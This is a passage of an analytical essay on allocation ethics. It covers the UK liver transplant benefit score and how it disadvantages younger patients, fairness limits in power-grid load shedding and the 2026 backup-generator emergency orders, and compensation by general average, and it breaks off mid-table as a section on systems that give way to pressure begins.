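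In the scheme's first two years, deaths on the waiting list fell significantly and patients lived longer from the day they joined it, while survival after a transplant did not get worse. The later figures are less impressive. Before the scheme, 10 to 11 percent of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. Since then, the figure has varied by year from 6 to 12 percent. One-year survival after a transplant has not changed significantly.

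So the scheme did much better than the old system in its best years and no better in its worst. Covid disrupted some of those years, and the number of brain-dead donors has fallen. The comparison also can't isolate the score's effect, because the UK switched from regional to national offering at the same time.

### A score that depends on who can wait

In 2024, researchers tested how age affects the score, using records of patients whom the Scottish Liver Transplant Unit in Edinburgh had assessed since 2002. They had complete data on 1,808 people who were ill enough for the waiting list, and added realistic synthetic data. Patients aged 60 or over and those aged 25 to 49 were equally ill by three standard measures, but the older group's median score was 1,317 and the younger group's was 706.

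| Median prediction, in days | 60 and over | 25 to 49 | Older minus younger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival with a transplant | 1,599 | 1,573 | 26 |
| Survival without one | 263 | 861 | −598 |
| First row minus second | 1,336 | 712 | 624 |

The last row differs slightly from the median scores because subtracting two medians doesn't give the median of the differences. Differences in how long patients can survive without a transplant account for 598 days, or 96 percent, of the 624-day gap, while differences in how long they live after one account for almost none of it.

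The five-year limit explains much of this. Five years is 1,826 days, and with a transplant, the typical patient in each group is predicted to live through more than 85 percent of them. A younger patient who would survive 861 days without a transplant could score at most 965, well below the older patient's 1,336, even if the operation were certain to succeed. The score is the same whether the younger patient would then live another five years or another forty.

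Younger patients' scores can rise as they get sicker. In the Edinburgh model, an older patient could reach a score that was likely to bring an offer while still too well to meet the UK's minimum criteria for a transplant. Many younger patients had to become severely ill to reach such a score. In 2023, agediscrimination.info reported that younger patients waited 156 days longer on average than those over 60.

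The scheme also shifted livers from younger patients to older ones, and death rates on the waiting list became roughly equal across ages, which counts in its favor. This resembles the lottery that gives both motorcyclists the same chance of death. That lottery is easier to defend when neither chose to be robust. Anyone who objects to the longer waits has to say whether they would accept unequal death rates to shorten them.

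### A wrong principle or a short horizon

Younger patients could object that the score measures benefit badly, or that benefit is the wrong thing to measure. The first objection should worry even the scheme's supporters. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* lists increasing the number of life-years gained from transplanted livers as one of the scheme's aims, and life-years gained from the sixth year onward count toward that aim.

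Prosepe, van Geloven and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating conditional survival benefit for the allocation of scarce resources*, define benefit in a way that makes the limit explicit:

$$\text{benefit}(L) = \int_0^L S_1(u)\,du - \int_0^L S_0(u)\,du$$

S₁(u) is the probability that the patient is alive after time u with the transplant, S₀(u) is the same probability without it, and L is the time at which counting stops. Suppose an older patient would live one year without a transplant and 12 years with one, while a younger patient would live three years without one and 30 years with one.

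| Horizon | Older patient's gain in years | Younger patient's gain in years |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 4 | 2 |
| 10 years | 9 | 7 |
| 14 years | 11 | 11 |
| 30 years | 11 | 27 |

Doubling the horizon to ten years would not change the order. With a transplant, both patients would still be alive at ten years, so the ranking would again depend only on who would die sooner without one. In this example, the younger patient comes first only if the horizon is longer than 14 years.

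Real patients may not differ so sharply. *Impact of Diverse Clinical Characteristics on Survival Benefit of Liver Transplantation* (2026) followed people for longer and found that a transplant added 4.93 years for those aged 18 to 29, 6.43 for those aged 30 to 49, 6.30 for those aged 50 to 69 and 3.67 for those aged 70 and over. The two middle groups gained almost the same, whereas the Edinburgh study found a two-to-one advantage for older patients. But the youngest group still gained less than people in their fifties and sixties. Transplant recipients may also have differed in other ways from the people they were compared with, who didn't receive transplants. The study also stopped counting years at a fixed horizon, which probably leaves out more of the gain for the young.

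Correcting the horizon would satisfy someone who wants livers to save as many life-years as possible. It wouldn't satisfy someone who thinks people have an equally strong claim to be rescued from death whatever their age or life expectancy. That person has a reason to put the sickest first. This principle doesn't clearly help younger patients either. If the predictions are right, the older patient has 263 days left and the younger one has 861, so the older patient is sicker in the sense that matters, even though their blood tests are the same.

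A different principle, "fair innings", would help the young. Some philosophers and health economists think everyone has a claim to a reasonable length of life, so someone facing death at 30 has a stronger claim than someone facing it at 65. On this view, the younger patient should have some priority even if both would gain the same number of years, a case in which a longer horizon would favor neither.

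All this assumes that the predictions are accurate, but Attia and colleagues found a case where they were implausible. Adding liver cancer to simulated patients with chronic liver disease lowered their chance of an offer, because the model predicted that they would live longer without a transplant if they had cancer. In the scheme's first three years, real patients with cancer were 1.58 times as likely as those with liver disease alone to leave the list because they had died or deteriorated. NHS Blood and Transplant updated the model's estimates in October 2022.

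The Edinburgh researchers warned that short follow-up and biases in waiting-list data could also distort the predictions behind the age gap. Prosepe and colleagues explain, for example, that patients tend to receive transplants as they get sicker, so those who remain on the list are healthier than those who left, and waiting can look safer than it is. If this affected younger patients more, the score would make them wait because of resilience they don't have.

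### The 2025 review

Patients raised these objections when NHS Blood and Transplant reviewed the scheme. In PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), seven patient organizations argued that the five-year limit underestimates the benefit to younger people. They accepted that fewer people had died waiting, but asked for a review of how age counts, a clearer explanation of the calculation, and the inclusion of quality of life in it. The score counts days of severe illness the same as any other days of survival. One patient, who received a liver at 39, had waited more than three years and by the second year was too ill to work or do much except nap on the sofa.

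The review's draft report recommended that a new scheme not use age as an unadjusted variable, according to *NLOS*, PSC Support's September 2025 response. PSC Support represents people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a bile-duct disease that doctors often diagnose in patients in their twenties or thirties. It backed the recommendation because the review linked these patients' long waits to the weight given to age. It also supported proposals for a right to appeal, a tool for looking up one's score, and a needs-based score that includes quality of life.

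Under the word "unadjusted," a new score could still use age in combination with other facts, or use a longer horizon over which youth counts in a patient's favor. If age predicts an earlier death without a transplant, ignoring it would shorten younger patients' waits partly by letting more older patients die. Counting quality of life raises a similar problem, because someone with unbearable symptoms and years to live would sometimes get a liver ahead of someone with months to live.

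In December 2025, Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead the implementation. Rowe had co-written the letter about cancer patients. The change has been slow. *Acceptance of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, published in July 2026, still describes the benefit score as the current scheme. PSC Support had already complained that some adjustments agreed more than five years earlier had never taken effect.

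The same organization has moved faster on hearts. The News International's *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (2026) reports that the organization announced on December 2, 2026, that children would get much higher priority for suitable adult donor hearts from the following week. Children had been behind adults in the queue for hearts from donors aged 16 or older, and doctors and families had complained that children waited five times as long as adults.

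### Sickest first, greatest benefit or a lottery

Most countries put the sickest liver patients first. Eurotransplant, which allocates organs across several European countries, has used the Model for End-stage Liver Disease, or MELD, since 2006. MELD combines three routine blood measurements to estimate who is most likely to die soon. Neither Eurotransplant nor the United States gives older patients priority the way the UK score does.

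Evidence also supports the sickest-first rule. David Goldberg and colleagues found that the American system minimizes deaths before transplant, according to the University of Miami Miller School of Medicine's *Liver Transplants*. This doesn't contradict the UK findings. *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* explains that the British simulation also compared the candidate rules with the UK's older system, in which each transplant unit chose among its own patients. A rule can reduce deaths compared with that system without being the best at preventing deaths on the waiting list.

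The main objection to sickest-first is that some patients are so ill that a transplant barely helps them. *Liver transplantation in elderly patients* warns that without a limit on severity, the rule can lead to futile operations. The UK excludes the clearest cases before ranking anyone, by listing only patients who are expected to survive long enough after a transplant. Among those who remain, doctors can predict death on the list better than survival after surgery, which is a practical reason to give need more weight. *Survival benefit from liver transplantation for patients with and without hepatocellular carcinoma* notes that experts still disagree on whether benefit should count in allocation.

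A lottery would give patients A, B and C an equal chance. The liver would then add 5.6 years of life on average, compared with 8 if it went to B. A third of the time it would go to C, who could have waited. This is a lot to give up for equal chances when patients' prospects differ so much. A lottery is more attractive when their prospects are similar, or when nobody can predict them well enough to rank the patients.

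The UK scheme already contains a lottery of this kind. Some patients have "variant syndromes", conditions that may make life miserable without making death imminent, such as an itch so severe that the patient can't sleep. A survival score would nearly always rank these patients last. So a computer randomly selects about a tenth of the livers that reach this stage (491 of 4,910) to go first to a separate queue, ordered by waiting time. This gives patients who can wait first claim on a share of the livers, however high sicker patients score.

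Covid shifted liver allocation toward urgent patients. From late March to early July 2020, NHS Blood and Transplant suspended named offers based on the score and let centers consider a liver for any clinically urgent patient. In January 2021, centers formally suspended their non-urgent patients from the active list, and most returned to it in April. The patients who could best survive a delay again had to wait.

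Triage for intensive care often put the burden on less resilient patients instead. In March 2020, Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence told hospitals to assess adults' frailty when deciding who should receive critical care. Disability groups objected, and within days the institute told doctors not to use the frailty scale for younger people or for people with stable long-term disabilities. That year, the American bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and colleagues proposed that hospitals favor patients who would benefit most and draw lots among those with similar prospects.

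Minimizing harm can therefore burden the frail as well as the strong. Priority depends on how much difference the treatment makes, not on how ill the patient is. If a ventilator would do little for a very frail patient but would save a sturdier one, minimizing deaths means treating the sturdier one. Like the younger liver patient, a frail person who is denied the ventilator did not choose their condition.

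### Whether patients' conduct should count

Some differences between patients do come from choices. Drezga‐Kleiminger, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025), in *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?*, compare two patients who are alike except for why each has twice the average risk of rejecting a new liver. Patient N's risk comes from the immune system, while Patient B's comes from a predicted failure to take the drugs that prevent rejection. A rule that maximizes benefit treats them alike, since both are equally likely to lose the liver.

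Drezga‐Kleiminger and colleagues find no ethically relevant difference between the two predictions, and defend using both. One objection is that refusing B a liver punishes B in advance. B may die before having the chance to take or skip a single dose, and so would never have controlled the conduct that counted against them. One reply is that B may be responsible for past behavior that made the predicted lapse more likely. Drezga‐Kleiminger and colleagues doubt that this justifies holding patients morally accountable in advance, and base their defense mainly on the benefit to others.

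That seems the safer argument, but it requires accurate predictions. Suppose the average patient has a 10 percent chance of losing the liver by missing doses and B has a 20 percent chance. Four out of five patients like B would not lose it that way. The same is true of N, but nobody would think N had been wrongly suspected of anything. A transplant team can also reduce B's risk by helping B take the drugs, so it has a reason to try that before lowering B's priority.

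In a survey of 172 UK adults by the same researchers, 78.6 percent thought predictions of better adherence should count in allocating livers, and 76.5 percent said the same of lower future alcohol use. Only 24.7 percent wanted to count lower future criminality, and 21.2 percent greater contributions to society. Participants seem to have distinguished conduct that affects the transplant from conduct that reflects on the person. When asked about lowering a particular patient's priority, 69.8 percent accepted doing so because of a prediction about medication, and 91.9 percent because of a prediction unrelated to behavior. So patients' control over the predicted outcome mattered to some people, though the sample is small.

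Alcohol is a harder case because it can affect both parts of the benefit score, survival with a transplant and survival without one. Suppose one patient stopped drinking and would now live 500 days without a transplant, while another kept drinking and would live 250. If each would live 1,600 days with a transplant, the drinker's score is 1,350 and the abstainer's is 1,100. Like the helmeted rider, the abstainer has lower priority because they took care. But if the model predicts that the drinker will return to drinking after the transplant and live only 1,300 days, the drinker's score falls to 1,050 and the abstainer comes first.

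The second calculation is closer to how transplant teams think. Drezga‐Kleiminger and colleagues report that under UK guidelines, teams should select patients who are unlikely to return to damaging drinking, and that relapse is the strongest available predictor of death after a transplant. Here, maximizing benefit protects the cooperative party. The first calculation is still concerning, though it probably wouldn't encourage drinking, because someone who stops may recover enough to live longer or need no transplant, which is worth far more than a higher place in the queue.

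A luck egalitarian could go further and lower the priority of people whose past drinking caused their illness, even if they will never drink again. The case for this is weak because addiction reduces control, genes and other causes also contribute to liver disease, and losing a chance at life is a very harsh penalty for drinking. A designer may also count conduct without meaning to. The benefit score includes hepatitis C status, which predicts how the virus will affect a new liver but is also associated with injecting drugs and with alcohol use. Someone who caught the virus from a blood transfusion is then scored using a prediction based partly on other people's behavior.

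Refusing a vaccine raises both questions again. In January 2022, a Boston hospital declined to list a man for a heart transplant because he refused a Covid vaccine. The drugs that prevent rejection weaken the immune system, so the hospital could justify the requirement by the expected outcome without blaming him. He could also have met the requirement in a few weeks, which answers much of the worry about punishing people for things they haven't yet done. Someone with a medical reason to avoid the vaccine would have a strong claim to an exception.

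The dispute over intensive care was different, because refusing the vaccine made people sicker and so gave them a more urgent claim to a bed. When unvaccinated patients filled intensive care units, hospitals postponed operations for people who could wait, many of them vaccinated, so cooperative people bore a burden that others could have avoided creating. But doctors who turned unvaccinated patients away would have been denying them lifesaving care because of a past choice, and would have had to judge at the bedside whether fear, misinformation or poor access to care explained it. If vaccination changes a patient's chance of surviving treatment, doctors can take that into account without judging the choice. Israel's priority for registered organ donors, by contrast, rewards conduct that doesn't affect how well a transplant will work.

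### A fair share of the waiting

Younger liver patients can't make the same objection as the helmeted rider. They didn't choose to be resilient, so placing them lower on the list doesn't penalize prudence. They also can't argue that older patients should bear the burden of their own frailty, because older patients didn't choose that either. If younger patients have a complaint, it must be about how long one person should have to wait for the benefit of others.

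The liver score is easier to defend on this point than the crash rule because a patient's score rises as they get sicker. This limits the burden, as it is limited for the richer taxpayer but not for helmeted riders. But patients reach that limit by losing their health, and a transplant may not restore the work, income and years they lost while waiting.

One remedy would be to give patients credit for time spent waiting. If each day on the list added one point, a typical younger patient whose health stayed the same would catch up with a newly listed older patient after 624 days. With two points a day, it would take 312. The older patient they overtook would have a predicted 263 days to live and would need another liver within that time. According to NHS Blood and Transplant, about 70 percent of patients receive a transplant within two years of joining the list, so many of these older patients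 would get one, but some would die.

The British Liver Trust says that waiting time mostly doesn't count because research shows that it serves none of the three aims of need, utility and benefit. That is a good reason to ignore it if those are the only aims, but it doesn't address the separate aim of giving patients a fair share of the livers. However, if waiting time counted, doctors could list patients earlier to raise their priority.

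A safer remedy might be to reserve a small number of livers for people who have waited unusually long, as the scheme already does for variant syndromes. If 20 livers a year went to typical younger patients instead of typical older ones, the score's estimates imply a loss of 20 × 624 days, or about 34 years of life. Much of that loss may come from the five-year limit, since when researchers followed patients for longer, those aged 30 to 49 gained slightly more from a transplant than those aged 50 to 69.

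## Power cuts, backup generators and payment for bearing the loss

A shop that loses power for an afternoon could be compensated for most of its losses, but nobody can give back the health that a patient loses while waiting for a liver. Grid operators also face repeated shortages with the same customers, so they can spread the burden over time. If a system can minimize harm and still treat the resilient party fairly anywhere, it should be able to do so with power cuts.

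### The smallest cut and who bears it

Electricity supply and demand have to match from moment to moment. When a storm or a breakdown leaves too little supply, the operator must cut off some demand or risk losing the whole grid. Engineers call the task of doing this with the smallest total cut the minimum load-shedding problem. Sundar, Deka and Bent (2023), in *Fairly Extreme*, state it as

$$\min \sum_i d_i$$

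subject to

$$\sum_g p_g = \sum_i (d_i^{\max} - d_i), \qquad 0 \le d_i \le d_i^{\max}$$

$$p_g^{\min} \le p_g \le p_g^{\max}, \qquad |b_{ij}(\theta_i - \theta_j)| \le p_{ij}^{\max}$$

Here d<sub>i</sub> is the power cut at place i, d<sub>i</sub><sup>max</sup> is the demand there, and p<sub>g</sub> is the output of generator g. The first condition makes generation equal the demand that remains after the cuts. The second and third stop the operator from cutting more than a place uses or running a generator beyond its limits. The last keeps the flow along each power line within what the line can carry. That flow depends on a property of the line, b<sub>ij</sub>, and on the difference between the voltage angles θ at its two ends.

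Suppose three areas each need 100 megawatts for an hour, but the grid can supply only 240 megawatts in total. North has homes with electric heating, Center has shops, and South has offices with their own generators. Losing a megawatt-hour does $1,000 of damage in North, $500 in Center and $100 in South.

| How the operator divides the cut | North | Center | South | Total cut | Total damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
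| All in North | 60 | 0 | 0 | 60 | $60,000 |
| Equally | 20 | 20 | 20 | 60 | $32,000 |
| All in South | 0 | 0 | 60 | 60 | $6,000 |

The formula gives all three rows the same score because it counts megawatts regardless of who loses them. An operator who cares about damage can multiply each d<sub>i</sub> by a weight. With the damage figures as weights, the whole cut goes to South, which can cope best. South would still take the whole cut if the damage figure were $101 in the other two areas, although this would save only $40 compared with equal cuts.

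That extreme result comes from assuming that the last megawatt-hour an area loses does no more harm than the first. If damage grew with the square of the cut and the weights stayed the same, total damage would be lowest with cuts of 4.6 megawatts in North, 9.2 in Center and 46.2 in South. South, the stronger area, would still bear most of the burden, but not all of it.

Sundar and colleagues tested weights on a standard model of a small grid with ten places that use power. They simulated 9,765 combinations of five broken lines and gave two of the ten places double weight. Those two places' average share of the cut fell from 15.8 to 9.8 percent, but the cut moved to places with lower weights. The average Gini index, which runs from 0 for equal cuts to 1 when one place bears everything, barely changed, from 0.86 to 0.85. Weights decide who gets protection, but they don't stop the rest of the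 burden from falling on one customer.

### What it costs to cut evenly

Sundar and colleagues propose adding a fairness limit to the problem. With n places, the operator may use only those cuts that satisfy

$$\left(1-\varepsilon+\varepsilon\sqrt{n}\right)\sqrt{\sum_i d_i^2} \;\le\; \sum_i d_i$$

The square root is large compared with the sum when a few places bear most of the cut. Setting ε to 0 allows any division, and setting it to 1 requires equal cuts.

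A fairness limit can greatly increase the total cut. Suppose there is plenty of power, but a broken line forces North to lose 30 megawatts whatever happens elsewhere. Without a fairness limit, the total cut is 30 megawatts. With ε at 0.5, the operator must also cut about 6.4 megawatts in each of the other areas, for a total of 42.8. With ε at 1, the total is 90. North gets no more power in either case, so it is hard to see whom the extra cuts benefit. Philosophers call this leveling down.

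In the simulations, the largest increase in the total cut rose steadily with the limit:

| Fairness limit ε | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest increase in the total cut | 24% | 74% | 142% | 234% | 402% |

These are worst cases, so the total cut usually increased by less. With ε at 1, only 634 of the 9,765 cases had any solution. Minimizing the largest single cut, a form of maximin, could increase the total even more, making it eleven times as large in the worst case.

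A fairness limit also works alongside weights. With ε at 0.6, doubling the weight of the two protected places reduced their average share of the cut from 17.9 to 2.5 percent, while the limit kept the other places' cuts from becoming too unequal.

Equal megawatts are a crude measure, since a cut that a city would hardly notice could black out a village. Fang, Wang and Ding (2024), in *Equity-aware Load Shedding Optimization*, compare the share of its demand that each area loses. If r<sub>i</sub> is that share and r̄ is the average, their "grid Gini coefficient" is

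$$G = \frac{\sum_i \sum_j |r_i - r_j|}{2n(n-1)\,\bar r}$$

The test used the same standard grid, with demand doubled to 518 megawatts and the largest generator removed. That left 440 megawatts of supply, so at least 78 megawatts of demand had to be cut. Without a limit on G, the cuts fell on three of the eleven places that use power, and one of them lost nearly all its power. With G held to 0.05, almost every place lost a little. The total cut grew by only 1.03 megawatts, and the total cost by 1.27 percent.

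Fairness probably added so much less to the losses here because the grid had lost a generator rather than power lines. When generation is short, a megawatt saved almost anywhere helps everyone, so moving the cuts around wastes little. When lines are down, power saved in one place may not be able to reach another. Fang and colleagues' result comes from a single breakdown on a small model, but it suggests that an operator who is short only of generation has little justification for always cutting the same customers.

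The place that lost nearly everything wasn't resilient either. Because of network limits and the power lost along the lines, cutting supply there did the least total harm. An operator who minimizes total harm may burden people simply because of where they live, which is even harder to justify to them than burdening them because they can cope.

### Rotation that remembers

An operator can also rotate the cuts among areas. Sundar and colleagues mention a method by Kody, West and Molzahn for scheduling the shut-offs that prevent power lines from starting wildfires. It weighs the largest single cut against the total and repeats the calculation over time. The simplest way to account for past cuts would be to keep a running total of each area's losses and cut power to the area that has lost the least.

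If the shortage in the example happened three times and the areas took turns, each would lose 60 megawatts once. The total cut would be the same as if South bore it every time, but the damage would be $96,000 instead of $18,000.

The operator could equalize damage instead of megawatts. Over 13 shortages, North would be cut off once, Center twice and South ten times, and each would lose a total of $60,000. South would be cut off most often because its generators reduce the damage from each outage. The lottery that equalized the two motorcyclists' chances of death had the same flaw, since it canceled the advantage of wearing a helmet. A rotation can share either the inconvenience or the harm fairly, but neither kind compensates owners for buying their generators.

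### The emergency orders of January 2026

In January 2026, as Winter Storm Fern approached, US Energy Secretary Chris Wright asked grid operators to be ready to call on backup generators at data centers and other large sites. A data center that switches to its own generators frees grid power for everyone else and loses relatively little. In *Energy Secretary Prepares to Unleash Backup Generation Ahead of Winter Storm Fern* (2026), the Department of Energy put the country's unused backup generation at more than 35 gigawatts.

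Wright then issued orders under section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, which lets the secretary require power generation in an emergency. The Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-01* covered Texas from January 24 to 27. *Order No. 202-26-06* covered PJM, the company that runs the grid in all or part of 13 states and Washington, D.C. It applied from January 26 to 31, and the department later extended it to February 2. Duke Energy received a similar order for the Carolinas.

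The Texas and PJM orders let the operator require large users to run their backup generators "as a last resort" before or during a level 3 emergency, the highest level, at which operators start cutting off ordinary customers. In its *Notice Regarding Behind the Meter Emergency Procedure* (2026), PJM told generator owners that the order was a requirement and would apply only after operators had used all available generation and all the customers who had signed up to reduce demand. Operators would therefore turn to volunteers first, then to generator owners, and cut off other customers last.

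Both orders exempted generators that serve a critical need, including those at hospitals, 911 call centers, water treatment plants, air traffic control, military sites and gas pipelines. The exemption works like a very high weight in the load-shedding formula. Large users without generators had nothing to switch on, so among large users that weren't critical, the duty fell only on those that had bought backup generators for protection.

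The orders were vague about payment, each stating that "rate recovery is available" under the statute but setting no price. They also said the generators would not count as capacity resources, which grid operators rely on to be available, and left owners to pay any emissions fees. Analysts at the research firm Capstone, cited by the trade publication Utility Dive, saw no revenue stream for owners who weren't already in a demand-response program, which pays customers for using less electricity. They also thought only about 9 gigawatts might be available, not 35, and called the orders a political tactic.

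Texas almost certainly never used the generators. ERCOT's *Winter Storm Fern* (2026) reports that the Texas grid operator declared no energy emergency and didn't even ask people to save power. PJM wrote on January 29 that it expected to manage without the generators. Florida, which had its own orders during a cold snap just after the storm, did use them. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Prevented Blackouts & Saved American Lives During Winter Storms* (2026) reports that more than 100 organizations ran about 300 megawatts of backup generation on February 2. That is less than 1 percent of the department's 35 gigawatts. The department also reported that hundreds of Publix grocery stores had switched to their generators, but it didn't say how much any owner received.

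The title's claim about saving lives is hard to test. More than a million people lost power in the storm, mostly in the Southeast, according to Fortune's *Over a million people are losing power during a freezing snowstorm* (2026). In Texas, at least, the outages came from ice and falling trees breaking power lines, which data center generators can't fix. But the grid came close to running short. Power Magazine's *Five Winters After Uri* counts 26 energy emergency alerts during the storm, two of them at level 3, and quotes the head of the North American reliability organization calling it "a near-miss event".

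Running the generators also burdens people who don't own them. Many of the generators run on diesel, and Wittenberg (2026) points out in *Wright uses deep freeze to unleash data center generators* that the orders could expose nearby communities to dangerous emissions. Texas's amended order allowed generators to exceed federal pollution limits, according to ERCOT's *January 24 and 25, 2026, DOE 202(c) Orders* (2026). Nobody proposed to pay the neighbors, who are neither resilient nor responsible for the shortage.

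The government has kept issuing such orders. PJM asked for another in May, arguing that using data centers' generators could help it avoid "residential load shed". It asked again in late June. Hale (2026), in *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*, reports that during a heat wave in early July, the department told East Coast data centers to use their generators so that residents could run air conditioning. Another order followed in October. A government that repeats an emergency order whenever the weather turns bad has adopted an allocation rule, and the generators' owners can fairly ask for its terms in advance.

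### Texas puts the rule in a statute

Texas had already written such terms into law. Senate Bill 6 took effect on June 20, 2025, and covers users with a peak demand of at least 75 megawatts, according to Balch & Bingham's *Texas SB 6 Overhauls Rules for Large Energy Loads in ERCOT* (2025). The law has both compulsory and voluntary parts.

Under the compulsory part, ERCOT can have utilities require large users to run their backup generators or cut their demand. It must first use up every service it can buy on the market, except those that stabilize the grid's frequency. Butler Snow's *Texas legislature adopts new law regarding large load interconnection and operation* adds that ERCOT must give reasonable notice, and that this power applies only to users whose generators can meet at least half of their demand. When utilities are cutting off ordinary customers, they must also be able to cut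 off large users. According to the law firm Pillsbury, this rule applies only to users that connect after December 31, 2025, and excludes critical industrial and gas facilities.

Under the voluntary part, ERCOT buys reductions in demand competitively from large users that choose to offer them.

This is fairer than the January orders in one important way, because a company that connects in 2026 knows the rule before it builds and can choose another site, plan for interruptions or offer its flexibility for sale. The owners covered by the January orders had only a few days' notice, and had bought their generators for their own use without knowing that the government might requisition them.

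The law is less generous about payment for compulsory cuts. When ERCOT calculates prices, it must treat these cuts as if it had blacked out ordinary customers. Butler Snow explains that this limits how far the cuts can lower the wholesale price. The rule protects power plants' income. The user who had to switch to backup power benefits only by not having to buy power at that price.

### Whether large users cause the shortage

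So far, the generator's owner has looked like the helmeted rider, who took precautions and is worse off because of them. Many people see data centers differently. If data centers caused the power shortage, they are more like the students who jumped in front of the truck.

PJM gives this view some support. In *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*, Howland (2026) reports that surging demand from data centers is driving PJM's capacity shortfall, and that PJM thinks this demand could grow by 70 gigawatts by 2038, about half of its record winter demand. A company that plans a data center can foresee that it will strain the grid. It can also wait, build elsewhere or bring its own supply, so it seems to meet Kauppinen's conditions for being responsible for a risky situation.

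Causation alone is a weak reason to blame the company running the data center. If a 100-megawatt data center and 50,000 two-kilowatt heaters are running on the same cold night, turning off either would free the same amount of power. Being new or large doesn't make the data center the cause. The better argument is that the company had a reasonable alternative, while the households couldn't stop heating their homes.

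The size of the shortfall is also partly a forecast. PJM planned to buy 6,800 megawatts of new capacity to cover it, but the figure could be as low as 630 because utilities have since lowered their forecasts for large users (Howland, 2026, *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*). And the argument doesn't apply to the Florida supermarkets, whose freezers didn't create a boom in demand.

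PJM tried to turn the idea into a rule. Data Center Frontier's *PJM's New Data Center Power Equation* describes PJM's plan, under which new large users that neither brought nor paid for new capacity could lose power first in a shortage. The January orders put the burden on large users because they owned generators, whereas PJM's plan would have spared those that added generation to the grid. The plan fits the case for protecting cooperative parties much better because it rewards companies that do their share.

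On October 9, 2026, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) rejected most of the plan, finding that it intruded on the states' authority and might be discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). By mid-November, PJM and other grid operators had filed new proposals (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). PJM now wants to review large users and new generators together, and other operators propose rules on flexible demand and on users who bring their own capacity.

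### Paying people to accept the cut

Under an interruptible contract, a customer agrees in advance that the operator may cut its supply, in return for a payment or a lower price. An operator who buys such agreements from the cheapest bidders will cut much the same customers as one who weights cuts by damage. In the three-area example, South would offer to go without power for a little over $100 per megawatt-hour, and the operator would cut South. But South would have agreed to the cut and would make money from it. Because South names its own price, the operator doesn't have to guess how much damage the cut would do. A company that expects such payments also has more reason to buy a generator.

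Bids measure harm reliably only among customers who need money about equally. A family behind on its rent might give up a night's heating for $10, while a richer family in a better-insulated house asks for $200. The operator would then cut power to the poorer family, even though the cold hurts them more. This is a good reason to rely on such contracts for data centers and factories but be much more careful about offering them to households.

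Suppose South has signed nothing. Compared with equal cuts, putting the whole cut on South saves North $20,000 and Center $10,000 but costs South an extra $4,000. The economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed in 1939 that a change is an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead. North and Center could easily do so here, but South is $4,000 worse off until somebody pays it. The January orders had the same problem, since they told owners that recovery was available without settling how much they would get or from whom.

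Payment has worked better for owners who signed up beforehand. *DOE 202c Emergency Order Specified Resources* (Baker and Helm, 2026) gives PJM's guidance on a related order from July. A customer in an emergency program can qualify for emergency energy payments if it cuts its grid use by running a generator it is allowed to run only because of the order.

How much South should get depends on how much of the loss it should have borne anyway. A $4,000 payment leaves it as well off as under equal cuts, while $6,000 covers its whole loss, as if it had no share in the common problem.

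### Sharing the loss of cargo

Maritime law has a much older answer, called general average. When a captain throws some cargo overboard to save a ship in danger, the owners of the ship and of all the cargo share the loss in proportion to what each had at stake. Suppose a $600,000 ship carries two cargoes, worth $300,000 and $100,000, and the captain throws the second overboard. The loss is a tenth of the total value, so the shipowner pays $60,000, the owner of the surviving cargo pays $30,000, and the owner of the lost cargo bears the remaining $10,000.

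The captain can then minimize harm by throwing out whatever cargo saves the ship at the lowest cost, because a separate rule determines who pays. The fairness limits on load-shedding instead spread the loss by moving the power cuts themselves, which is why they can waste so much power.

Suppose each of the three areas would lose its full 100 megawatt-hours in a grid collapse. North would lose $100,000, Center $50,000 and South $10,000. South's $6,000 loss is 3.75 percent of the $160,000 total, so each area bears 3.75 percent of what it would have lost. North pays $3,750, Center pays $1,875 and South bears the remaining $375.

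Merchants might be happy with this result, but it charges people in heated homes the most because the cold would hurt them the most. An operator could instead divide the bill by electricity use or income. If large users did create the shortage, it could charge them more. General average has a similar rule, under which an owner whose own fault endangered the ship can lose the right to collect from the others.

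Full payment does not resolve every complaint. An owner whom the government orders to run a generator can object to being forced, as Stemplowska's complying state can, even if the payment covers all the fuel. This complaint seems minor when the order prevents a blackout and the law gave fair warning. The neighbors' complaint about diesel exhaust is more serious, because paying the owner does not compensate them.

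### Why payment fails when the loss is a life

Payment works for most power cuts because the loss is temporary, money can replace most of it, and the person who suffered it is alive to receive the money. None of this is true of a motorcyclist killed by a car. General average has the same limit. Roman jurists left free people on board out of the calculation because they held that nobody can put a price on them.

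One might instead pay riders beforehand for the risk. People accept money for small risks, for example when they take dangerous jobs. But a rider who would accept $500 for a 1 in 10,000 risk of death would probably not accept $1.5 million for a 3 in 10 risk, although the price per unit of risk is the same, because the larger the risk, the less likely the rider is to live to use the money. Payment could therefore compensate riders for the tiny extra risk of sharing the road with harm-minimizing cars, as Morgan-Knapp's proposal would allow, but nobody could make such a deal at the moment when the car chooses.

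Power cuts can also kill people. The January orders cite more than 200 deaths from Winter Storm Uri, which cut power to millions of Texans in 2021. Someone who depends on an electric breathing machine can't sell that power at any sensible price, and neither a fair rotation nor a refund would help them if the machine stopped. An operator has to exempt such people before it counts the megawatts it can cut or asks for bids. Among the remaining customers, it can cut power to those who would lose least and make the others pay them.

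## Assistants and vehicles that give way to pressure

Unlike a grid operator that cuts off whoever loses least, a system that gives way to pressure puts the burden on whoever doesn't push, even if they lose more than those who do. Giving way is often the least harmful choice in the middle of a standoff, so it can look like harm minimization. But once people know that a system gives way, they have a reason to start standoffs.

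### The game of chicken

In the game of chicken, two drivers speed toward each other and the first to swerve loses. If neither swerves, they crash. Something similar happens at a crosswalk without a signal. Suppose a pedestrian and a car arrive together, waiting takes 5 seconds, and a collision is as bad for each of them as losing a million seconds. The table shows the losses in seconds, with the pedestrian's first.

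| | Car waits | Car goes |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian waits | 5, 5 | 5, 0 |
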